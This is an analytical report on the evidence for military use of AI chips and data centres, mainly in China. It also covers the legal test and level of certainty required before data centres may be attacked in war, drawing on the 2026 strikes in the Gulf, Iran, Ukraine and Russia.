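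It is also hard to see how the data centre would help the silos. A missile field needs secure communications and launch equipment, but not AI chips nearby. If China's missile forces wanted to use chips in Yiwu, they could do so from Beijing. The two sites probably share a prefecture because both need a lot of empty land.

The data centres' declared purpose is to train large language models, and their expected users include Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The energy supply explains the location. *The Uyghur Reader*, a digest by the Uyghur rights group UHRP, reports that Hami is presenting itself as an AI hub that runs on local solar, wind and coal power. Since 2022, a national programme has also encouraged companies to send computing work from China's crowded east to the west, where energy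 is more plentiful.

This explanation accounts for the location without a military customer, but it doesn't rule one out. The expected users could still link the site to the military. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records. Those records would be worth following up because they could identify a buyer and a task. They wouldn't connect the work to Yiwu, though, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and an army unit could run one on its own computers without the company's help.

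The chips may also not exist in such numbers. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 of them or could do so, according to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian. The filings are evidence of what local officials and companies planned, and if the hall in Yiwu is half empty, it would be of limited use to either start-ups or the military.

### Does one policy make every site suspect?

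Some American officials and analysts think the distinction between civilian and military data centres means little in China. Since the mid-2010s the Chinese government has pursued a strategy called military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces so that each can use the other's technology. Chinese law also requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and allows the government to requisition civilian property for national defence. These officials and analysts therefore regard any Chinese data centre as a military asset, whatever its tenants are doing, because the army could take it over at any time.

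This is largely right as a claim about capability. It gives an export official reason to worry about any large shipment of chips to China, because a promise of civilian use would be hard to enforce once the chips arrived. The claim may also justify a somewhat higher starting estimate of military use for Chinese sites.

But the policy applies to every Chinese site, so an analyst can't use it to show that Yiwu is more likely to serve the army than Horinger, or that either is more likely to do so than a supermarket chain's data centre. Its likelihood ratio is 1 when comparing one Chinese site with another. Someone who relied on the policy alone would call the whole Horinger campus military, even though Cottier and Bye expect a mix of users there.

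The argument also assumes that the policy works as intended. In a 2021 study, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that it was still more aspiration than reality, and that Chinese private companies faced real obstacles to defence work. If every company already served the army, the government would have had little need for a strategy to bring them in.

Commercial computing is also tied to the armed forces in the United States, although American companies are freer than Chinese ones to refuse defence work and to challenge the government in court. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the government can order companies to give defence contracts priority. Few people would conclude from the Pentagon contracts that every Google building in Nebraska is a military site. They would want to know which services the Pentagon had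 bought and where Google was running them.

The Chinese military publishes some of its tenders and contract awards, and researchers at Georgetown University have used thousands of these notices to identify companies that sell it AI products. The notices are incomplete because the most sensitive purchases are the least likely to appear. But a contract award is evidence that a company does sell to the military, not just that it could, and an analyst can then look for the computers that the company uses.

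## Tracing stockpiled chips to their users

A contract notice can identify a company that sells AI products to the Chinese army, but the company's chips could be in a warehouse, its own data centre or a cloud company's data centre. Chips in storage draw no power and need no special building. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, mounted in servers of eight, have about the volume of three 40-foot shipping containers, so satellite images reveal almost nothing about them. Once installed, the chips need about 10 megawatts and a large cooling system. If the owner then rents them out, nothing changes outside the building, and investigators can identify the customer only from contracts and computer logs.

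### From the factory to the tenant

Chips are easiest to trace at the start of the supply chain because few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the existing chips once, then check that they stayed where their owners had declared them. No international register of chips exists, so outsiders have to combine records that different people keep for different reasons.

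| Stage | Typical records | What they can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Factory and packaging records | How many chips exist | Who will buy them |
| Sale | Invoices and company accounts | First buyer and quantity | Whether the buyer will keep them |
| Customs | Import and export declarations | Type of goods, value and countries | Often the chip model; the final user |
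| Resale | Online listings and court cases | That some chips changed hands | The total, and most of the buyers |
| Installation | Permits, images and company statements | Place and rough quantity | Whose work the chips do |
| Rental | Contracts, bills and logs | Customer and dates | Often what the customer uses the results for |

Sales records may not identify the company that installs the chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are in use. Analysts therefore can't treat the gap between chips sold and chips found in data centres as a hidden stockpile, because some of the missing chips will be in transit or on an assembly line, and others will be in data halls that nobody has examined.

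Customs records are most useful when two countries' records of the same trade differ. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips by that route. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods changing destination on the way. A sixfold gap is hard to explain that way, but it doesn't show who received the servers.

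Resale listings are weaker evidence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The quantities sellers listed implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and brokers may list chips they only hope to obtain.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news investigations point to nearly 300,000, which is close to the bottom of the range, and the higher estimates allow for undetected smuggling. Smuggling is not in itself evidence of military use, because AI start-ups that can't buy the chips legally have the same reason to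 use smugglers as weapons laboratories do.

Renting hides the user of a chip even when the sale was open and legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent commercially. For nearly half of that stock, knowing the owner does little to identify the user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless something like a "know your customer" rule makes cloud companies verify their clients' identities. Such a rule would help less in establishing what those clients use the chips for. Microsoft knew that the Israeli defence ministry was its customer and still had to investigate what the ministry was doing with its services.

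### How many chips have a known owner?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner and located about 15% of the total in identified data centres. These numbers are in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, so one of Google's recent chips counts as about 2.3, while older chips count as less than one.

The 15% is also based on an earlier, smaller total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compared about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 large American sites with roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. The located share has since grown quickly, reaching 26% at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million of the 20.2 million sold through 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. By September it was 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, just below December's 46%.

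Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the tracked computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 4.5 million H100-equivalents have no individually named owner. About 1.12 million of these are listed under "China" and 3.36 million under "Other".

This remainder leaves room for hidden facilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but "Other" mostly means that Epoch AI hasn't broken the category down. It includes smaller cloud companies, national research laboratories and ordinary firms that buy their own chips. One of those cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity and isn't hidden. The located share also rose from 15% to 46% in about a year, which suggests that much of the gap consists of sites researchers hadn't yet looked for.

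The estimates are rough, and a bookkeeping mistake can distort them. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. That is almost as much as the entire stock it estimated China had acquired through official channels. An error that size is far larger than a secret reserve of 50,000 chips, so an analyst can't find such a reserve by subtracting one of these totals from another.

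Even a perfect list of chip owners would not show who uses the chips or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of AI chips, but they rent most of them, and Epoch AI's count assigns those chips to the cloud companies. Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, products such as search, and outside customers. The count's "China" category covers companies based in mainland China, whoever their customers are, and doesn't imply that the Chinese government owns the chips. It also excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

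In autumn 2026 Epoch AI published *AI Chip Users*, a separate set of estimates of who uses the chips. It covers five American developers so far, and Epoch AI often has to infer their computing from their spending or available power. The estimates get one step closer to end use, but knowing the developer doesn't reveal whether a bank, a hospital or an air force is using its models.

### Military users in American export law

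Under American export rules, a seller needs a licence before shipping covered goods if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are for a military end use or a military end user. Military end uses include building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Military end users include armed forces, national police, government intelligence organisations and anyone else, even a private company, whose work is meant to support military end uses.

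Since October 2022 the United States has also required licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to any Chinese buyer. Officials therefore do not have to judge end use to decide whether a licence is needed, but the rule makes the performance limit very important. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limit, which it could sell to ordinary Chinese companies but not to military ones. Whether a sale of those chips was allowed depended on what the seller knew about the buyer.

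The Entity List gives sellers names to check, which is simpler, but the list can easily miss related companies. The US government listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but didn't add several of its subsidiaries until two years later. If the buyer is an unlisted cloud company, checking its name also doesn't screen its customers.

American officials can visit a buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. In China they need the cooperation of the commerce ministry, whose officials accompany them. Delays became so common that in October 2022 the US government set a timetable. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days, US officials can add the buyer to a list of unverified companies, and after another 60 days they can start moving it to the Entity List. This gives China a reason to allow checks, but a company can be penalised for its government's refusal.

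Officials can guard against resale by visiting a site to confirm that the buyer exists and the servers are where they should be, and by comparing serial numbers with sales records. But even if every server is there, they learn little about what the servers have computed, and even less about who used them over the network. Visits work better for machine tools than for rented computers because machine tools are harder to use remotely.

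In January 2026 the United States began considering licences case by case for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a more capable successor to the H100. Military use remains forbidden, and the conditions for a licence include independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume of the same product sold to American customers. The exporter must also certify that the buyer has adequate security and screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

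Laboratory tests can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, and the volume limit caps how much computing power China gains, but neither identifies who uses the chips. The customer-screening condition does cover users, including those who use a chip without taking delivery of it. However, it relies on a Chinese company to screen out the Chinese military, and Chinese law could oblige that company to help the military.

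### What Chinese procurement records show

Researchers can also start from military purchase contracts. In 2022, a team at Georgetown University found 24 contracts from 2020 in which Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies bought AI chips. The team could identify 97 chips, nearly all American designs. This established that the Chinese military was buying American chips through ordinary dealers, but the purchases predate both the controls and the current generation of AI.

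A Reuters review of tenders in January 2024 found that the trade had continued on a small scale. An army unit in Wuxi had sought three Nvidia A100s in October 2023 and one H100 the following January, when both were under export controls. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which was on the US Entity List, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model. A tender shows that a buyer wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves that the chip was delivered.

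A 2025 Georgetown study of suppliers examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, about three-quarters reported no state ownership. The Chinese military therefore buys AI from a wide range of private firms, and an analyst who watched only the big state arms companies would miss much of the trade.

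The small numbers of chips could mean that the military needs few advanced chips, that it makes its large purchases in secret, or that its suppliers own the chips and sell it the finished product. The spread of private suppliers makes the last explanation more likely for at least some of the work. If a contractor trains a model on its own servers, the military's purchase record will list software but no chips.

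### Sixteen chips at Chang Guang

Chang Guang Satellite Technology, in north-eastern China, builds and operates a commercial fleet of imaging satellites called Jilin-1. On 3 December 2026 the American broadcaster CNBC reported that the company had trained an image-recognition model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. CNBC also reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had bought one of the company's satellites and used it to watch American bases. Headlines quickly combined the two claims, such as Clubic's *Seize puces NVIDIA ont entraîné l'IA d'un satellite acheté par l'Iran* ("Sixteen Nvidia chips trained the AI of a satellite bought by Iran").

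The company's own researchers documented the chips in *CGEarthEye* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the work took 150 days on 16 A800s. They trained five versions of the model on 15 million satellite images, then tested it on standard tasks such as classifying landscapes and detecting objects. In a district of Shenzhen, it found about 83% of the tower cranes, and about 95% of the objects it marked as cranes were cranes. A model that can find cranes can probably also find aircraft if trained on labelled examples.

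There is also some evidence of military purpose. Yi and colleagues list "national security surveillance" among the uses of Jilin-1, alongside farming and city planning. Clubic, following CNBC, quotes a stock-exchange document in which Chang Guang calls its technology essential to building a worldwide database of major military targets. This is much more specific evidence than a general policy of military-civil fusion, because the company is describing its own plans. But it is only evidence of intention, and it doesn't concern Iran.

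The date of the chip purchase is missing. Nvidia designed the A800 in 2022 to comply with the first American controls and could sell it to commercial buyers in China until the United States banned it in 2023. Sales to military users were illegal throughout. Some of the training images are from the last quarter of 2023, so the company must have done at least part of the training after the ban, but it could have bought the chips earlier. Nvidia says its deliveries to Chinese customers complied with the rules. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he didn't know the details and that Nvidia would look into them.

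Even an early purchase might have broken the rules if Chang Guang was a military end user at the time. Kasapoglu's *War Above War* describes it as linked to the Chinese armed forces, and its interest in military targets supports that. But the US Treasury sanctioned it only in December 2023, for supplying images to Russian forces, so a seller who checked the sanctions list a year earlier would not have found it. The seller's knowledge matters legally, but nobody has published the invoice or named the seller.

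Reports also disagree about who sold the satellite, TEE-01B. CNBC says it was Chang Guang. The Financial Times, which broke the story in April 2026 using leaked Iranian military documents, named another Chinese company, Earth Eye. China in Space's *Iran Allegedly Using Chinese Satellite Images, Surprising U.S. Space Force* (2026) could reconcile the two accounts. It says Chang Guang built the satellite for Earth Eye, which made a deal with the Revolutionary Guard in September 2024 for about 250 million yuan ($37 million). Chang Guang may still have been involved in the sale. A month before the deal, Warrick and Mekhennet's *Iran seeks China's help with surveillance satellites, officials say* reported that Chang Guang and the Guard had exchanged delegations several times.

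The leaked documents are fairly strong evidence that Iran used the satellite for military purposes. According to Kyiv Post's *Iran Used Chinese Satellite to Target US Bases, Investigation Finds*, they indicate that the satellite photographed American bases in Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Bahrain and Iraq before and after reported attacks. China's foreign ministry denied any state link. In May the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, Earth Eye and a third Chinese company for providing imagery that enabled Iranian strikes.

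Nobody has shown that the model processed any of those images. The known dates allow the training to have come before or after the sale, although Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, puts it before. The training could have finished in mid-2024 or still been under way in 2025, when the satellite already belonged to the Guard.

The model could plausibly work with the satellite. Its training images had a resolution of 75 centimetres, and TEE-01B, from the same manufacturer, has a resolution of 52 centimetres. But an Iranian analyst wouldn't need AI to find large aircraft at a well-known air base. According to UNITED24 Media's *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns*, American defence intelligence has linked AI-labelled images to Iranian strike planning, but it named the third sanctioned company, MizarVision,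 as their source. There is therefore less reason to suppose that Iran used Chang Guang's model.

A contract for image analysis, or Iranian files containing the model's output, would be much better evidence. A copy of the model found in Iran would be weaker evidence, because Yi and colleagues promised to publish the model online, where anyone could download it.

A satellite could not have found Chang Guang's sixteen A800s, which fit in two large servers and draw about 6 kilowatts. Even a very strict treaty might not have covered the room they were in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents should be in a monitored facility, and these come to only about five. It would also require approval for training runs above 10²² operations. At full speed, the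 chips could have done about 6.5 × 10²² operations in 150 days. Chips run below full speed in practice, and the company divided the time between five models, so it may not have exceeded that limit. But a set of chips well under the size limit can still exceed the training limit.

### When is a civilian stock a military reserve?

Stockpiled chips sitting in a warehouse would be the slowest to bring into military use. They would need power and cooling, then installation and testing, which could take months unless an empty data hall was ready. A cloud company can reassign installed chips to a new customer in hours, so chips already used by civilian tenants are the more useful reserve for a government that needs computing power in a crisis.

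Some military work would take longer to move. Secret work may need its own machines, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need changes to run well on Huawei's. Taking over a large share of a cloud company's chips would also disrupt banks, factories and perhaps other parts of the government.

How much this reserve matters depends on the task. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's count of official purchases plus its median estimate for smuggling. One per cent of that is 18,000, or more than 3,000 times what Chang Guang used. Almost any country has a large enough reserve for work on the scale of an image-recognition model, so a larger civilian stock adds nothing for such work. The size of the stock matters more for training the largest models or running thousands of detailed simulations at once, because a military user might want much of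 a country's chips for these tasks.

The whole stock is therefore a military reserve in the sense that a military could use it, but so are trucks, ports and mobile-phone networks. This doesn't show that the owners bought the chips for war. To infer that from the number of chips, an analyst would need to show that it exceeded civilian demand, as Zhang tried to do with China's uranium enrichment. Zhang could add up what the reactors needed, but AI has no comparable figure because a company can always train a larger model or serve more users.

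The timing of purchases is also a poor clue while governments keep changing the rules. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800 chips for delivery that year, amid fears of new American controls. After the US imposed new controls that October, Tencent told investors it had one of China's largest stocks of AI chips, enough to develop at least two more generations of its own model. Huawei has stockpiled components too, and according to Epoch AI it supplements scarce Chinese-made memory with stockpiled foreign memory. A military buyer would also hurry to order before a ban. If military and civilian buyers are about equally likely to do so, a rush of orders has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely helps to tell them apart.

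Chips that stay in their boxes for years would be more puzzling, because chips lose value quickly. According to Epoch AI, the American company Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, in chips it makes with Google. That is more than China's total estimated stock at the end of 2025. A company that left chips idle while it had spare power and waiting customers would need a good explanation. But the chips could be idle because a building is delayed or a grid connection is missing, or because the company fears it could not get replacements later.

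Records of who paid for the chips and who has a right to use them would distinguish between explanations for a stockpile better than quantities or dates would. If a defence ministry had paid for the chips, or a contract gave the army priority in using them in an emergency, that would be evidence that someone planned a military use, even if civilian customers were using every chip in the meantime.

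## Data centres as targets in war and the rule on doubt

Unlike an analyst, a commander considering an attack on a data centre has to decide who is using it, even if the evidence is unclear. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. This was probably the first time a country at war had deliberately attacked commercial data centres.

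### The Amazon sites in the Gulf

The strikes started fires and cut power, and the firefighting did further damage, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, also suffered damage, apparently because a drone hit something nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the data centre.

The outages disrupted banking, aviation, logistics and stock-market systems, as Jain (2026) reports in *Data Centres Become Prime Targets As Drone Warfare Transforms Modern Battlefield*. People in Dubai and Abu Dhabi reportedly couldn't pay for taxis or order food. In September, after months of trying, Amazon concluded that it could not recover some customers' data, according to *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

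Iran has given two reasons for the strikes. State television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work, which suggests, if the translation is accurate, that Iran didn't yet know their end use. But according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, Iran also claimed specifically that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. In March, Just Security found no public information that any military had used these particular data centres, or that the strikes had affected American operations.

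### Strikes in Iran, Ukraine and Russia

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. The digital-rights group SMEX says one was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. On 11 March a missile hit a data centre of Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. An article from Georgia Tech cites a report that American or Israeli forces had apparently fired the missile.

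These links are better evidence of military use than anything public about the Amazon sites. The Guard is a military force, and the United States sanctioned Bank Sepah in 2007, accusing it of financing Iran's missile programme. But the Guard also owns ordinary businesses, and a bank can have military customers without its computers doing military work, so neither link shows what the machines were doing in March.

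On 31 March Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Nvidia. Another drone reportedly struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. A list of companies gives even less evidence about a particular building than Iran's earlier claims in March.

Russia began a series of attacks on Ukrainian data centres in September. Its defence ministry said that one of them, De Novo in Kyiv, was a main exchange point for internet traffic serving Ukraine's forces, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026). The ministry said another, belonging to a bank, stored and processed military intelligence, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply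 Routes* (2026). Sputnik gives no evidence for either claim. The first is plausible, because soldiers' traffic probably passes through any large exchange, but so does almost everyone else's. After a strike on a data centre in Dnipro in early December, a military commentator told the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, without giving figures, that such centres used most of their resources for the war.

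On 8 October a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. The attack shut down the data centre, which housed two of Yandex's supercomputers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Network connectivity at Yandex fell to about 70% of normal, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Ukraine also hit Yandex data centres in Kaluga and Vladimir, and attacked one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

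The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a factory that makes machine tools, some for the defence industry. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says it was unclear whether the drones were meant for the data centre, the factory or both. If the factory was the target, Ukraine wouldn't need to show that Yandex did military work, but it would have to weigh the expected damage to the data centre.

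Ukraine struck the data centres to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarises a report by Politico Europe. That would be a valid reason if the data centres were used for such work. Other explanations from the Ukrainian side are weaker legal justifications. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had helped to make social media less toxic (EuroZprávy.cz's *Je to ještě legitimní cíl?*). Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that hosting bots or propaganda accounts doesn't make a data centre a lawful target. An unnamed official said Ukraine wanted to show Russia that two could play this game, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. But Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional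 Protocol I, a treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

### The test, step by step

The same protocol, agreed in 1977, defines a military objective in two parts. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the definition as customary law, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*. The American military's manual also uses the definition.

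For a shared commercial data centre, a commander can usually set aside two of the four criteria. Such a building isn't military by nature, as a missile launcher is, and its location rarely matters unless it stands on a base. That leaves use, meaning what the armed forces do there now, and purpose, meaning what they will do there later. (The legal term "purpose" is therefore close to what arms-control analysts call intention.)

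The commander next asks whether this use contributes effectively to military action. Storing intelligence, planning operations or running a model that picks out targets would all qualify. According to Just Security, the threshold is relatively low, but some government work would fall short of it, such as a data centre that holds only the personnel files of park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. Bank Sepah is a harder case because states disagree about economic targets. The United States counts some that sustain an enemy's war effort, while many other states want a closer connection to the fighting.

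Attacking the site must also offer a concrete military advantage at the time of the attack. If an army trained a model in a data centre last year but has since moved the model elsewhere, the past training alone does not give an attacker that advantage. Schmitt (2026) stresses in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that both conditions must hold. A building can therefore contribute to a war without being a lawful target.

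Specialists disagree about how backup copies affect this step. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US military academy at West Point, think that destroying a server might give no definite advantage if the same information is stored in several other places. In their post for the Lieber Institute, they apply this even to very valuable computers that have enough substitutes. According to Just Security, a strike would still bring an advantage, but a smaller one, which would justify less civilian harm. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says the assessment must ignore redundancy.

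Just Security's position fits the treaty's text better than UNIDIR's. The treaty refers to the circumstances at the time, and these surely include an enemy's ability to carry on from another site. UNIDIR's approach is easier to apply, though, because an attacker can rarely see an enemy's backups.

Backups also reduce civilian harm. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. The attack affected only about one customer in 20 because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's translation of a *Scientific American* article. A strike might likewise do little to disrupt a military tenant with similar arrangements.

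If the data centre passes both parts of the test, the commander still has to compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

### What a cloud contract shows

Amazon is one of the Pentagon's cloud contractors. During the war with Iran, American forces reportedly used Claude, an AI model whose main cloud provider is Amazon. Just Security infers that this work presumably relied on Amazon data centres, but there is no evidence here that it ran in the Emirates. The legal test applies to the object under attack, so it depends on whether that building serves the military.

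Suppose a cloud company with a defence contract has 100 data centres, and the armed forces use five of them. Someone who knows only about the contract should put the chance that any one building is in military use at 5%. The contract is evidence of military use, because the figure would be lower without it, but it also raises the figure for the 95 buildings the armed forces don't use.

American rules on data storage make military use of the Gulf sites less likely. A cloud contractor must keep the Pentagon's data in the United States unless the data centre is on Defense Department premises or an authorised official allows another location. The sites that Iran struck were not on American bases, so storing Pentagon data there would have required an official's permission. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether officials gave that permission, and they probably would not readily give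 it for classified data.

The rule doesn't bind the armed forces of the Emirates, Bahrain or Israel, and some armies do store sensitive data abroad, as the Israeli unit did with intercepted calls in the Netherlands. The rule also seems to apply less clearly to running AI models than to storing files. According to Just Security, AI work was the more likely military use, if there was any, because armies want computing close to the fighting to avoid delays. That argument applies only to urgent tasks such as guiding a drone, not to analysing a week of intercepted calls.

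### Before any military use

Alcala and Nasu would let an attacker act earlier than Just Security would. They write that a data centre may qualify as a military objective by its purpose before any army has used it. Owning the equipment or having a contract for its military use can be enough to show an adversary's intent. Servers with special capabilities, such as the processing power to simulate a battlefield in real time, could also qualify.

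The two positions on contracts are closer than they appear. Alcala and Nasu refer to a contract for the military use of particular equipment, which is much more specific than a company's general agreement with a defence ministry. The positions still differ on how certain the future military use must be. Just Security requires it to be almost certain, while Alcala and Nasu require a sufficient basis to believe it will occur.

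Alcala and Nasu point out that states have long treated oil refineries and similar infrastructure as military targets because of their military potential. But an army at war will almost certainly burn fuel from its country's refineries, whereas it may never need a particular cloud company's chips. Nearly all such chips can do military work, so a test based on capability alone would cover almost every large AI data centre. If that test let an American commander treat a Chinese company's data centre as a military reserve, it would also let a Chinese commander do the same to Google's data centre in Nebraska.

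Alcala and Nasu, however, reject any presumption that such infrastructure is targetable, and they still require that an attack offer a definite advantage in the circumstances. For an idle reserve, that requirement may be the main limit on attack, since destroying chips that the enemy isn't using and could easily replace would gain the attacker little.

### How sure an attacker must be

The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if there is doubt about whether it is a military objective. Additional Protocol I explicitly requires this for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools, and a commercial data centre seems to belong in that group. Since a 2023 revision, the American manual has also required commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

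Just Security points out that a commander must distinguish civilian objects from military ones before attacking, so nobody may bomb a data centre to find out what it does. The presumption would mean little otherwise. If Iranian state television described the motive correctly, the strikes broke this rule regardless of what was on the servers.

No commander can be completely certain, and the law doesn't require it. Just Security describes doubt as a continuum. How much doubt is acceptable depends on the value of the attack, its chance of success, the strength of the evidence, and the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target.

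Some simple arithmetic shows why the harm matters. Let *p* be the probability that the building is in military use, *A* the value of destroying it if it is, and *H* the harm of destroying it if it isn't. On average, the attack does more good than harm (from the attacker's point of view) only if

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*A* + *H*)

If a mistaken attack would do as much harm as a correct one would do good, the attacker needs more than 50% confidence that the site is military. If it would do nine times as much harm, the attacker needs more than 90%. Nobody can measure military advantage and civilian harm this precisely on one scale, and the law contains no such formula. The law is also stricter than the formula when the harm is small. If *H* were a quarter of *A*, the formula would allow an attack at just over 20% confidence, but the presumption forbids destroying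 a building that is probably civilian.

Attacking a data centre that supports banks and hospitals should require a level of certainty near the top of the range. In the hypothetical company with five military sites out of 100, raising the probability that a site is military from 5% to 90% would take evidence about 170 times as likely to be found at a military site as at a civilian one. Fences, power lines and a Pentagon contract are much weaker evidence than that. An intercepted message, a leaked bill or an employee with access to customer records might be strong enough, if the attacker could trust the source. The evidence must also be recent, because a military tenant could leave the building between the intelligence report and the strike, as easily as Yandex moved work to its other data centres after the fire at Sasovo.

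Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, saying that they were unlawful if the sites had no military use and almost certainly would not gain one, but that too little is public for a definitive judgement. That caution is right about war crimes, because a criminal case would depend on what Iranian commanders knew and intended. On the public evidence, Iran should still have presumed that the buildings were civilian. Iran may have had better evidence in secret, as American officials may have had before they destroyed the Al-Shifa factory. Finding a military customer in Amazon's records now would confirm Iran's guess but would not show that Iran had checked before striking.

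### Whose servers count

Suppose an army uses 200 of a data centre's 10,000 servers, and the data centre meets both parts of the test. Lawyers broadly agree that the whole building is then a lawful target, but they disagree about whether the attacker must count the loss of the other 9,800 servers as civilian harm.

The United States and Israel think an attacker need not count damage to the civilian part of an object, at least when nobody could strike one part without damaging the rest. A bomb or large drone striking a server hall meets that condition, because fire will probably spread to the machines the weapon misses. The ICRC and many others think the attacker must count damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian, and must look for a feasible way to spare them, such as a cyber operation against the military tenant or a strike on one wing.

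| Expected result of a strike on a shared data centre | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to people inside, or damage to neighbouring buildings | Counts | Counts |
| Destruction of purely civilian servers | Doesn't count | Counts, if the attacker can identify them |
| Loss of the data on those servers | Doesn't count | Depends on whether data is an "object", which lawyers dispute |
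| Deaths because hospital systems fail | Counts, if foreseeable | Counts, if foreseeable |
| People unable to order food or see a bank balance | Doesn't count unless physical harm follows | Doesn't count unless physical harm follows |

The losses that made the news in March therefore barely count on either view. In legal terms, families who can't reach their bank suffer only an inconvenience unless the outage causes something like severe hunger. Whether the data that Amazon's customers permanently lost would count depends on a question lawyers have argued about for years.

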